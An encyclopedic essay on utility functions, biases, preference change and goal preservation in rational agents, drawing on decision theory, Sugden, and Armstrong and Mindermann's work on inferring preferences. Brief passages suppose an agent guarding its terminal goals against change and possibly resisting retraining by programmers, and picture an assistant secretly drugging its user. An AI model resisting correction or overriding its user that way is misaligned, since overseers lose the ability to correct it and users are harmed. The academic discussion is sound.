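# Goal preservation and the stability of utility functions in rational agents

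## Utility functions, biases and the ways a goal can change

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, describes a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Most of the theory assumes that the utility function is fixed, so the agent learns about the world and revises its plans, but what it ultimately wants stays the same.

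People do not look much like rational agents with stable utility functions. They act against their stated aims, lose interest in things they once loved, and sometimes try to make themselves want something else. The problem is sharper for software, since a program might be able to rewrite the code that holds its goals. How stable should a utility function be, and does the term refer to anything inside an agent that could change?

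### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists derive utilities from preferences. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, her ranking does not show how much better one city is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that gambles could supply this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through the travel case. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

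The method works only if her preferences over gambles hang together. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms spell out what that takes:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
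- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, mixing the same chance of some third prize into both leaves that order as it was.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: EU = Σ p(o) · u(o).

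An agent's best choice can depend on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as on the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home means either getting wet (utility 0) or walking dry and free (utility 10), for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

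The zero point and unit of a utility function don't reflect anything about the agent's preferences. If an agent assigns utilities of 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, and every choice stays the same. Any function a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. An agent whose utilities all doubled overnight would therefore have the same goals. A meaningful change of utility function has to change how the agent ranks outcomes or gambles.

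Each of the axioms is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates a well-known defence of transitivity with a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer can lead her from A to C to B and back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer. Independence is harder to defend. Many people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2,400 that the two options share is removed, many people favour the riskier one. This pair of choices, known as the Allais paradox, violates independence, yet plenty of people see nothing irrational in it.

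Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. In ordinary life they aren't given, so Leonard Savage's 1954 theory represents an agent by two functions, a probability function for its beliefs and a utility function for its desires. This split matters in what follows because it separates a change of mind about the facts, which alters the probability function, from a change of goals, which alters the utility function.

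### A summary of choices or a part of the agent

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent with orderly preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that anything inside the agent corresponds to the utilities. An as-if utility function fits an agent's choices, whether or not the agent represents it. An explicit utility function is one that the agent represents and uses to choose its actions. A chess program that scores positions and picks the move with the best score has an explicit utility function, though a narrow one. A plant that grows towards the light has at most an as-if one. How to classify people is contested.

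Philosophers make nearly the same distinction using other terms. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls an interpretation "realist" if it treats utility as a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, and "constructivist" if it treats utility as a convenient way to represent preferences. The interpretation affects what can count as a mistake when someone's preferences violate the axioms. For a constructivist, that person has no utility function and so cannot fail to maximise it; any fault lies in the incoherence of the preferences. For a realist, there are still facts about what the person wants and how strongly, so one can ask whether the choices served those wants.

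The theorem does not show that the first reading implies the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice points out, an agent that can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described in other ways, including as having incoherent degrees of belief and not maximising expected utility. A defender can stipulate that having certain utilities means having the matching preferences, but must still explain why this description is more useful than its rivals.

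Experiments can go somewhat further. Psychologists who study animals test whether a behaviour is goal-directed or habitual, and one of their tests, described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), is to take the reward away. Experimenters briefly train a rat to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence that it represents a goal, since a rat acting on habit would keep going. The two rats would have behaved alike until the water moved. The test still leaves doubt about *which* goal the rat has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it is hard to tell a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more finely specified version of it, whether by testing behaviour or by examining the system's internal workings. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure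 and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. That conclusion seems too strong for the chess program, whose scoring function anyone can read, but it is much harder to dismiss for a brain or a large neural network.

Much of the dispute over stable goals depends on this difference. If a utility function only summarizes an agent's choices, then saying that it changed means that the choices now call for a different summary, and the agent has nothing in particular to guard. An agent could protect, copy, damage or edit an explicit utility function.

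### Policies, goals, biases and discounting

An agent's utility function describes what it wants, and its policy specifies what it does after each possible history of actions and observations. The two can change separately, so *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models two kinds of self-modification. In the first, the agent acts to change its future policy but leaves its utility function and beliefs the same. In the second, it acts to change its future utility function, and its policy changes as a result.

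An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For a runner who wants to avoid injury and has learned that regular stretching helps, stretching is an instrumental goal. In the umbrella example, the walker cares directly about the outcomes (dry, wet, encumbered), and carrying the umbrella matters only because it affects which outcome occurs.

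A bias is a systematic departure of choices from what would best serve the agent's goals, given its information. Bad luck and honest ignorance therefore don't count as bias, so a walker who leaves the umbrella at home because of a wrong forecast has shown none. The definition also assumes that one can identify the agent's goals independently of its choices. This is awkward for anyone who uses only as-if utility functions, because any behaviour fits some utility function if there is enough freedom in describing outcomes.

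Discounting shows how hard it can be to tell a bias from a utility function. To discount a good is to value it less the longer one must wait for it. The standard model in economics divides a good's value by (1 + r) for every period of delay, where r is the discount rate. Suppose a person today prefers one apple now to two apples tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50. The standard model cannot produce both preferences, because delaying both options in the first choice by fifty days reduces their values by the same factor and so cannot change which one the person prefers. Psychologists and behavioural economists instead model such people with hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

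The fit does not settle whether the impatience is a bias. John Rawls held that there is no rational ground for caring less about a part of one's life merely because of when it occurs, which would make the impatience a bias. Derek Parfit, however, viewed a person as a succession of overlapping selves, which suggests that caring less about one's distant future may be as rational as caring less about a stranger. If the apple-lover's pattern persists, she will take the single apple on day 50, against her present wishes, even though her way of discounting has not changed.

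### Four things people call changing one's goals

The most common kind of goal change leaves terminal goals intact. A shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may well switch brands if she stops believing it, though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. Richard Jeffrey formalized this kind of change in 1977. In his model, the agent's utilities for complete possible worlds stay fixed, and learning that a proposition A is true gives each option X the utility that "X and A" had before. Every instrumental preference can change this way without changing what the agent ultimately values.

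Value drift is a change in terminal goals that the agent did not choose. For example, someone may tire of a favourite mustard and come to prefer another brand without learning anything new about either. A report of drift can leave the new preference order unclear. If a person ranked three options A, B, C and now prefers C to A, the new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that the change alone does not tell us which.

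In deliberate self-modification, an agent sets out to change what it wants. Elijah Millgram's example is a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras his company offers so that he can sell them better. After the company lays him off, the dealer offers him a car with all of those extras, and he turns them down because he remembers how he came to want them. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine. A reader could equally conclude that the salesman's older goals had survived and took over once the new ones no longer earned him money. Ulysses, by contrast, leaves his desires alone and restricts his actions. He expects the sirens' song to make him want to stay on their island forever, so he has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes them. Both men act on the goals they have at the time. The case for goal preservation, in which an agent acts so that its future self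 keeps its present terminal goals, starts from the same premise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that one class of formal agents will not choose to modify their utility functions.

Other agents can also change an agent's goals. Parents who bring up a child to care about honesty shape what the child will value for its own sake, and the child has little say in it. Programmers do something similar when they retrain software to pursue a different objective. Like the mustard-eater, the child did not choose the change, but here another agent intends it, and the agent being changed might resist or trust that other agent.

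Only the first of the four fits easily into a theory with a fixed utility function. The others raise three questions. Does describing an agent by one fixed utility function turn its apparent biases into goals? Would a rational agent keep its utility function if it could change it? And how can utility functions change anyway?

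## Whether a fixed utility function turns biases into goals

A man sets his alarm for six every night because, he says, he wants to run before work. Every morning he switches it off and sleeps until eight. Most people would say that a weakness for immediate comfort keeps him from what he wants. Here is an argument that he has no such weakness:

1. The man maximises one fixed utility function.
2. His utility function is whichever function his choices maximise.
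3. His utility function describes his goals, and a choice is biased only if it serves his goals poorly.
4. So his choices show no bias, and sleeping until eight reveals only that he values sleep more than running.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 2 describes an as-if utility function, while premise 3 treats the same function as an account of his goals. The argument fails if a function can fit his choices without describing his goals, and it is extremely easy to find a function that fits his choices.

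### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any policy at all. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far and a for the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. Over thirty mornings the sleeper scores 30, and if he got up even once he would score at most 29. The recipe uses only his behavior, so it works equally well for a thermostat, a robot that twitches at random, or a rock, which scores 1 for lying still.

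The recipe needs a small change when actions affect how long the agent lasts. Suppose an agent following a policy walks off a cliff on day 3, for a total score of 3. An agent that stepped back on day 3 and then followed the policy for another 97 days would lose one point and gain 97, so the policy would no longer maximize the function built from it. We can fix this by giving an agent 0 for every day from its first departure onward. Premise 1 is then true of anything, however it behaves.

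Phil Goetz relied on this flexibility in "Morality is not about willpower", a 2011 essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Goetz argued that people construct utility functions as models to explain behaviour, and that with enough parameters such a model can fit anyone, however the brain produces the behaviour. On this view, a dieter fails because she expected more utility from the food than from being thinner, not because she lacked willpower. Yet Goetz also called immorality a kind of stupidity, which implies a standard that choices can fall short of. A simple function fitted to someone's choices would leave some of them unexplained, and one might call the systematic part of that remainder a bias. Adding parameters shrinks the remainder until the function fits every choice, and then there is no standard by which to call any of them stupid.

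Several commenters objected that people violate the axioms of expected utility theory and so have no utility function. Others answered that a sufficiently contorted function, one that varies with time if necessary, would still fit people's behavior. The critics called this a "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

The charge of emptiness is fair. Suppose the sleeper has stayed in bed for a hundred mornings. One 0/1 function gives him a point for staying in bed the next morning, another gives him a point for getting up, and the two agree about all hundred mornings so far. An observer can't tell which function is his without already knowing what he will do. The 0/1 function is also as long as the policy it describes, because it has an entry for every action after every history. Ordinary utility functions are useful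 partly because they are short. Ten numbers can replace the 45 pairwise comparisons among ten outcomes, and with the expected utility formula they also determine every choice between gambles over those outcomes.

Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, had already granted on LessWrong that an enormously complex utility function could in principle describe a person's preferences, but asked whether it was the most useful model. Sotala proposed decision field theory instead, a psychological model of how people deliberate. Suppose option A pays 200 if one event happens and costs 200 if a second event happens, while option B costs 500 in the first case and pays 500 in the second. If the events are equally likely, both options have an expected value of 0. In decision field theory, the person's attention shifts between the two events. A looks better by 700 when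 they think about the first event, and B looks better by 700 when they think about the second. These impressions accumulate until one option passes a threshold and the person chooses it. A deadline lowers the threshold, which gives more weight to the person's initial leaning, so the model predicts that hurried people will stick with the status quo more often.

A commenter on Sotala's post defended simple utility functions on the same ground, pointing out that they predict fairly well how buyers respond to prices. An observer can get some information about future choices from either model, but not from the 0/1 function.

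One critic of Goetz's position made a more technical objection. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function ranges over lotteries and must take every value in some interval, the critic argued, so a function with only the values 0 and 1 cannot be one. This confuses outcomes with lotteries. Imagine a climber who cares only about survival, so that every outcome in which she lives has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has 0. A lottery that leaves her alive with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.7, and other lotteries fill in the rest of the interval. Her ranking satisfies all four axioms:

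- Completeness and transitivity hold because she ranks lotteries by a single number, her chance of survival.
- Continuity holds because, if B's chance lies between those of A and C, some mixture of A and C matches it exactly.
- Independence holds because mixing the same third lottery into two others shrinks the gap between them and never reverses it.

The objection does point to a real oddity. When the sleeper buys a raffle ticket, his 0/1 function gives him a point for buying it, whether or not the ticket wins. The axioms still hold, but over gambles that nobody could offer him. To test them, an experimenter would have to offer him an even chance of a history in which he freely stays in bed and one in which he freely gets up, but nobody can award a free choice as a prize. The 0/1 function is therefore consistent, and for the same reason no choice he makes could count against it.

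### The Allais choices and finer outcomes

The commenters who cited the axioms had the Allais paradox in mind, in which many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33% chance of $2,500 combined with a 66% chance of $2,400, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The zero point is arbitrary, so let winning nothing have a utility of 0, and write x for the utility of $2,400 and y for the utility of $2,500. The first preference requires

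x > 0.33y + 0.66x, or 0.34x > 0.33y.

The second requires

0.33y > 0.34x.

No pair of numbers satisfies both.

So no utility function over sums of money fits these choices, but some utility function over histories trivially does. The two camps on LessWrong were each right about a different kind of outcome.

An intermediate option is to define outcomes by money and regret, rather than by money alone or by whole histories. Someone who turns down a sure $2,400 and ends up with nothing may feel much worse than someone who loses a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. Suppose we count "getting nothing and regretting it" as a separate outcome with a utility of −0.5, and set the utilities of $2,400 and $2,500 at x = 0.96 and y = 1. In the first choice, the gamble is now worth 0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.96 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9586, just under the 0.96 of the sure thing. In the second choice, the chance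 of $2,500 is worth 0.33 and the chance of $2,400 is worth 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.3264. Both common preferences now maximise expected utility, so the apparent error can be treated as an aversion to regret.

How much this defense gives up depends on what "regret" means. If it is only a label for losing in the first gamble, it has no consequences anywhere else. The same relabeling would make the stamp collector's circular preferences consistent, because "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" could count as different outcomes. If every change of circumstances creates a new outcome, no two choices involve the same outcomes, and no pattern of choices can violate transitivity or independence.

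If regret is a real feeling about what would have happened otherwise, it has testable consequences. Suppose an experimenter runs the second choice with a single draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 1 to 33 win $2,500 for a person who chose the larger prize, and tickets 1 to 34 win $2,400 for a person who chose the smaller one. A person who chose the larger prize will feel regret if ticket 34 is drawn. This lowers the expected utility of that option to 0.33 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.325, below the 0.3264 of the other, so the person with these utilities should switch to the $2,400 gamble. If she doesn't, this account of her choices is wrong. Describing outcomes more finely can therefore legitimately turn an apparent bias into a goal, provided that there is evidence of the goal beyond the choice it was meant to explain.

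### Sugden on true preferences

Economists face the same difficulty when people give inconsistent answers about what they value. Health services, for example, need to know how good or bad various states of health are, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. To place chronic back pain on this scale, an interviewer can use the method that gave Bangkok its utility of 0.75, and ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be exactly as good as living with back pain for certain. The interviewer can also work backwards, by offering the gamble with that chance and asking which state of health, for certain, would be just as good. A consistent respondent would answer "back pain", but respondents usually name a better state of health.

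In *Debiasing or regularisation*, Sugden (2022) examines in detail a correction that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. They attribute much of the discrepancy to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In their model, an outcome x below a person's reference point r has a felt utility of u(r) − λ[u(r) − u(x)], where λ measures loss aversion and equals 1 for someone who has none.

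Suppose that back pain has a utility of 0.6 and that λ is 2. When the interviewer offers back pain for certain, the respondent takes it as her reference point, and death feels like 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.6. She is indifferent when p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.6) = 0.6, which gives p = 0.75. When the interviewer then offers the gamble with a 75% chance of full health, she treats every outcome better than death as a gain and names a state with a utility of 0.75, which is better than the back pain she started with. To correct for this, Bleichrodt and his colleagues estimate u and λ from people's answers, together with two parameters for how people distort probabilities. They then keep u and set the other parameters to 1, which turns the model back into expected utility and gives back pain a utility of 0.6 again.

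The debiasing interpretation, as Sugden calls it, treats 0.6 as the respondent's true preference. On this view, she has consistent underlying preferences, loss aversion distorts them, and the correction removes the distortion. Sugden rejects this and argues that expected utility theory has no concept of bias. The theory requires a rational person to act on some preference ordering that satisfies the axioms. Many orderings do, and nothing in the theory makes one of them the true ordering of a person whose choices fit none of them. Without a true ordering, there is no standard for judging those choices biased.

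Sugden imagines a respondent who leans towards x when a question is framed one way and towards y when it is framed another. She knows that only the wording differs, has no firm preference, and asks why she should reconsider. Telling her about the axioms would not help her discover which option she truly prefers. A money pump would not settle the matter either, since it works on people who act consistently on cyclical preferences, and she may lack a preference.

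Sugden prefers to call the correction regularisation. A public planner has to divide a health budget and owes citizens consistent reasons. The planner therefore starts with a descriptive model of their choices, selects a normative model such as expected utility, and adopts a rule that converts any preferences the descriptive model allows into preferences the normative model allows. The rule should leave preferences that are already consistent unchanged. The planner does not claim that the citizens made mistakes. Bleichrodt and his colleagues come close to this view when they write that "there is no gold standard for utility". Their correction greatly reduced the discrepancy between the two kinds of question. Sugden takes this as good evidence that loss aversion causes the discrepancy, but not as evidence about which utilities are true.

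The choice of descriptive model can also change whether a preference counts as a goal or a bias. Suppose someone would give up an even chance of €100 for a sure €25. In the model of Bleichrodt and his colleagues, a curved utility function can explain this caution, and correcting for bias leaves it in place. In the version of prospect theory that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, caution over modest sums comes from diminishing sensitivity to gains. Sugden infers that Tversky and Kahneman would also treat this diminishing sensitivity as a bias, in which case the corrected person should require nearly €50 to give up the gamble.

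Sugden's argument shows that we cannot infer error from inconsistency alone, but it does not support inferring a hidden goal from the absence of error. If we cannot conclude from expected utility theory that the man who sleeps until eight is biased, we cannot conclude from it that he is pursuing what he truly values either. The argument also has less force for an agent whose goals we can identify independently of its choices. If a bug makes a chess program overlook captures by knights, the program plays worse by its own scoring function, and we can reasonably call the effect of the bug a bias.

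### Many planners for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this difficulty as a theorem and proved it. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software infers what people want from what they do. The software estimates a reward function, which scores each action in each situation; adding up the scores gives the utility of a whole history. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

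Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Observed behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The man with the alarm clock makes a small example. He faces two situations. At night he can set the alarm or leave it off, and in the morning he can get up or stay in bed. His policy is to set the alarm and then stay in bed. At least four pairs produce it:

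| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Staying in bed is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for setting the alarm and for staying in bed, 0 for the alternatives | Picks the action with the highest reward | What he wants |
| Anti-rational | −1 for setting the alarm and for staying in bed, 0 for the alternatives | Picks the action with the lowest reward | What he wants to avoid |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Outputs his policy whatever the reward | Neither good nor bad for him |
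| Everyday | 1 for setting the alarm and for getting up, 0 for the alternatives | Picks the highest reward at night and the most comfortable action in the morning | A bias |

The fully rational pair again uses the 0/1 reward function. Accepting premises 1 and 2 of the opening argument means choosing the fully rational planner for everyone. The man's behaviour cannot justify that choice, because it fits the other three pairs just as well.

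Whether we treat a person as fully rational matters a great deal when we try to help him. Suppose a digital assistant slips him a drug that makes him sleep until noon. If he is fully rational by definition, he now wants to sleep until noon, and the assistant has done him no harm. If the drug has disabled his planner, the process that turns his goals into actions, he still wants what he wanted before but gets less of it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions fit the same behaviour. They also warn that an assistant that considers him irrational can often increase his supposed reward by making his decisions for him.

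*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) measures such damage by regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and that of the best policy. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with the man's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted reward. A conference reviewer of the 2018 paper found little new in extending the bound to human preferences and urged more emphasis on the claim about simplicity.

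### Whether simplicity can pick the right pair

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists use Occam's razor and favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program for the sleeper's full policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair must be about that long or longer, because applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy. The fully rational pair comes very close to this minimum because it needs only the policy program, an instruction to reward whatever that program outputs, and an instruction to pick the highest reward. The anti-rational and indifferent pairs are nearly as short.

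Simplicity is also a poor way to distinguish a person's reward function from its negative. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. These results hold for "reasonable" programming languages, those in which such operations are short. An eccentric language could make any pair the shortest, but choosing one that favours the right pair would require already knowing that pair.

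The claim that the everyday pair is substantially longer than the minimum is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how much detail about bias the pair must contain. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would need thousands of facts like this, as well as verdicts on which patterns are biases, and people disagree about those verdicts. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices in 1974, they got different answers about what was rational, and some people changed their answers after hearing an argument.

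One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought the submitted version assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found the explanation in the rebuttal convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that a paper about human irrationality included no experiment with humans.

Occam's razor has a good defence. If the brain runs something like a planner on something like a reward function, and the shortest program for a person's policy does the same, then that program already contains the everyday pair. The three odd pairs have to generate the policy and then add their own instructions, so they are slightly longer. The complexity of human biases doesn't refute this defence, because biases affect behaviour and any program for the behaviour has to reproduce them. The defence depends on whether the everyday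 pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy, and nobody knows how long that program is.

Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that the everyday pair specifies both the person's behaviour and how far each choice falls short of their goals. A program that yields both should be longer than one that yields the policy alone. That is true if the shortfalls are hard to compute from the shortest program for the policy, but not if that program already contains the planner and the reward function as recognisable parts, which is the assumption behind the reply. The disagreement therefore depends on how brains are organised, and neither side can settle it by comparing program lengths.

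Even if the reply is right, the pair with both signs reversed remains a worry, because a helper that got the sign wrong would do the opposite of what the person wants. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a reversed pair that is three bits longer is still one eighth as probable as the correct one. The correct pair might even be the longer one, because a program that minimises a loss is at least as short as one that maximises a benefit. Simplicity can still help us choose between explanations. If a man gives to charity only when people are watching, "he wants to look generous" is a simpler explanation than "he wants to help the poor, but various biases interfere in private", and most of us would accept it for that reason. We also rely on a good deal of knowledge about what people tend to want.

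### Normative assumptions and evidence from inside

Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about someone's reward function or planner that one cannot learn by observing their behaviour. They compare the situation to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. People often agree about who is being irrational, and since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone.

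Engineers' methods also contain normative assumptions. They commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This assumption handles random mistakes well but systematic ones badly. Suppose a noisily rational man values staying in bed v units more than getting up to run. He then stays in bed with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). If he stays in bed thirty mornings in a row, the hypothesis that he prefers bed by one unit becomes e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times more credible relative to the hypothesis that he prefers running by one unit. His repeated lapses therefore count as overwhelming evidence of a goal.

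In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues instead wrote software that infers a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. Because its programmers decided beforehand that steep discounting belongs to the planner, the software can infer that the man wants to run and discounts the future steeply. Someone who considers impatience a legitimate preference could write equally good software that puts it in the reward function.

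Another approach is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge his hand by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching way of judging Bob's hand.

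Now suppose that Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. The call alone doesn't reveal which motive she has, but we can tell from the code if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Finding what plays this role in a human brain is far harder than reading a label. Evidence from inside an agent therefore narrows the range of plausible pairs, but interpreting it still requires assumptions about what the agent's parts represent.

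A related dispute about advanced AI also depends on the difference between behaviour and what produces it. Some writers argued that highly capable AI systems would have to maximise expected utility or waste resources, and would therefore pursue goals relentlessly. Rohin Shah replied that this does not follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) accepts that such a function can always be constructed but denies that this makes expected utility theory irrelevant, since a system can look coherent to an outside observer and still be in conflict with itself.

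In Grace's example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits these purchases perfectly, perhaps one that places great value on agreeing with salespeople. But if the assistant actually has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it has wasted money by its own standards, whatever function an observer can fit to the purchases. This gives the assistant or its makers a reason to change how it works, though what an agent would do about such a flaw is a separate question.

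Grace compares such cases to two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. An observer could conclude that both couples prefer to stay, but the second will probably drive off once they settle their argument. Grace does not claim to know how strongly such conflicts push agents towards consistency. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and a creature with nothing inside it that resembles a preference may feel no pressure at all. For the man with the alarm clock, the comparison suggests looking for signs of internal conflict. If he winces at his running shoes when he gets up at eight, and moves the alarm to the far side of the room that night, it is harder to believe that he simply values sleep more.

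## Whether preferences change or a fixed utility function responds to circumstances

A child who hates olives may order them at thirty, and a student who loves parties may become a parent who prefers quiet evenings. It seems natural to say that their utility functions have changed, but a theorist can always say instead that a fixed utility function is responding to new circumstances. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that in the standard models of rational choice, there is no genuine preference change.

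### Putting the date inside the function

Suppose that a woman's utility function over drinks is U₀ this year and U₁ next year. Define

U(x, t) = Uₜ(x),

where x is the drink and t is the year. U never changes. It gives different values to coffee this year and coffee next year, much as most people value an umbrella differently in rain and in sunshine. If her tastes depend on what has happened to her and not on the calendar, her personal history can take the place of t, and the function then covers the effect of every cup she has ever drunk.

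Sometimes an apparent change in preference is clearly a fixed utility function responding to circumstances. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes someone who enjoys lemon sorbet most at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream most on Fridays. On Monday a friend offers to deliver a tub on Friday and asks which flavour to bring. The person should obviously choose chocolate. They value the pleasure of eating all week, and only the flavour that gives the most pleasure changes. Pettigrew compares the case to preferring £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved.

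The t in U(x, t) can, however, stand for either the date of the ice cream or the date on which the person judges it. In Pettigrew's example only the date of the ice cream matters, because on both Monday and Friday the person ranks chocolate on Friday above lemon on Friday. If someone instead wants lemon for Friday when judging on Monday, but wants chocolate when Friday comes, no single ranking of Friday's flavours fits both days, so the function also needs the date of judgement. A "fixed" utility function that includes this date is a list of different utility functions, one for each date of judgement.

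### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

The best-known defence of fixed tastes is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the economists Stigler and Becker (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Their reason was practical, since economists who accept "tastes changed" as an answer stop looking for an explanation.

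Acquired tastes look like an obvious counterexample. Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that people do not want hours of music as such. They want appreciation, which they produce from time and skill:

U = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S).

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else the person consumes, t is time spent listening, and S is a stock of skill that past listening builds up. As S grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time, so the listener consumes more of it. Suppose an hour yields one unit when she is a novice and two once she is experienced. If she responds by raising her appreciation from one unit to three, her listening rises from an hour to an hour and a half, even though U has not changed.

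A heroin user wants euphoria, but past use, by contrast, reduces how much euphoria each dose produces. Suppose a user once got four units of euphoria from four doses but now needs two doses per unit. If he cuts back only to three units, he needs six doses, so he uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, again without any change in U. This happens only if his demand for euphoria responds weakly to its cost, so Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes addiction, and not the reverse. They also predicted that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would mostly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would mostly reduce consumption.

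These predictions have content, but the stability of tastes does not supply it. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

V(t, Z; S) = U(M(t, S), Z),

which ranks combinations of listening time and other goods. As S grows, that ranking changes. Someone who defines tastes over hours of music will say that the listener's tastes have changed, and someone who defines them over appreciation will say that they haven't. Both make the same predictions, because the predictions come from the rule for how S grows and from the shape of U.

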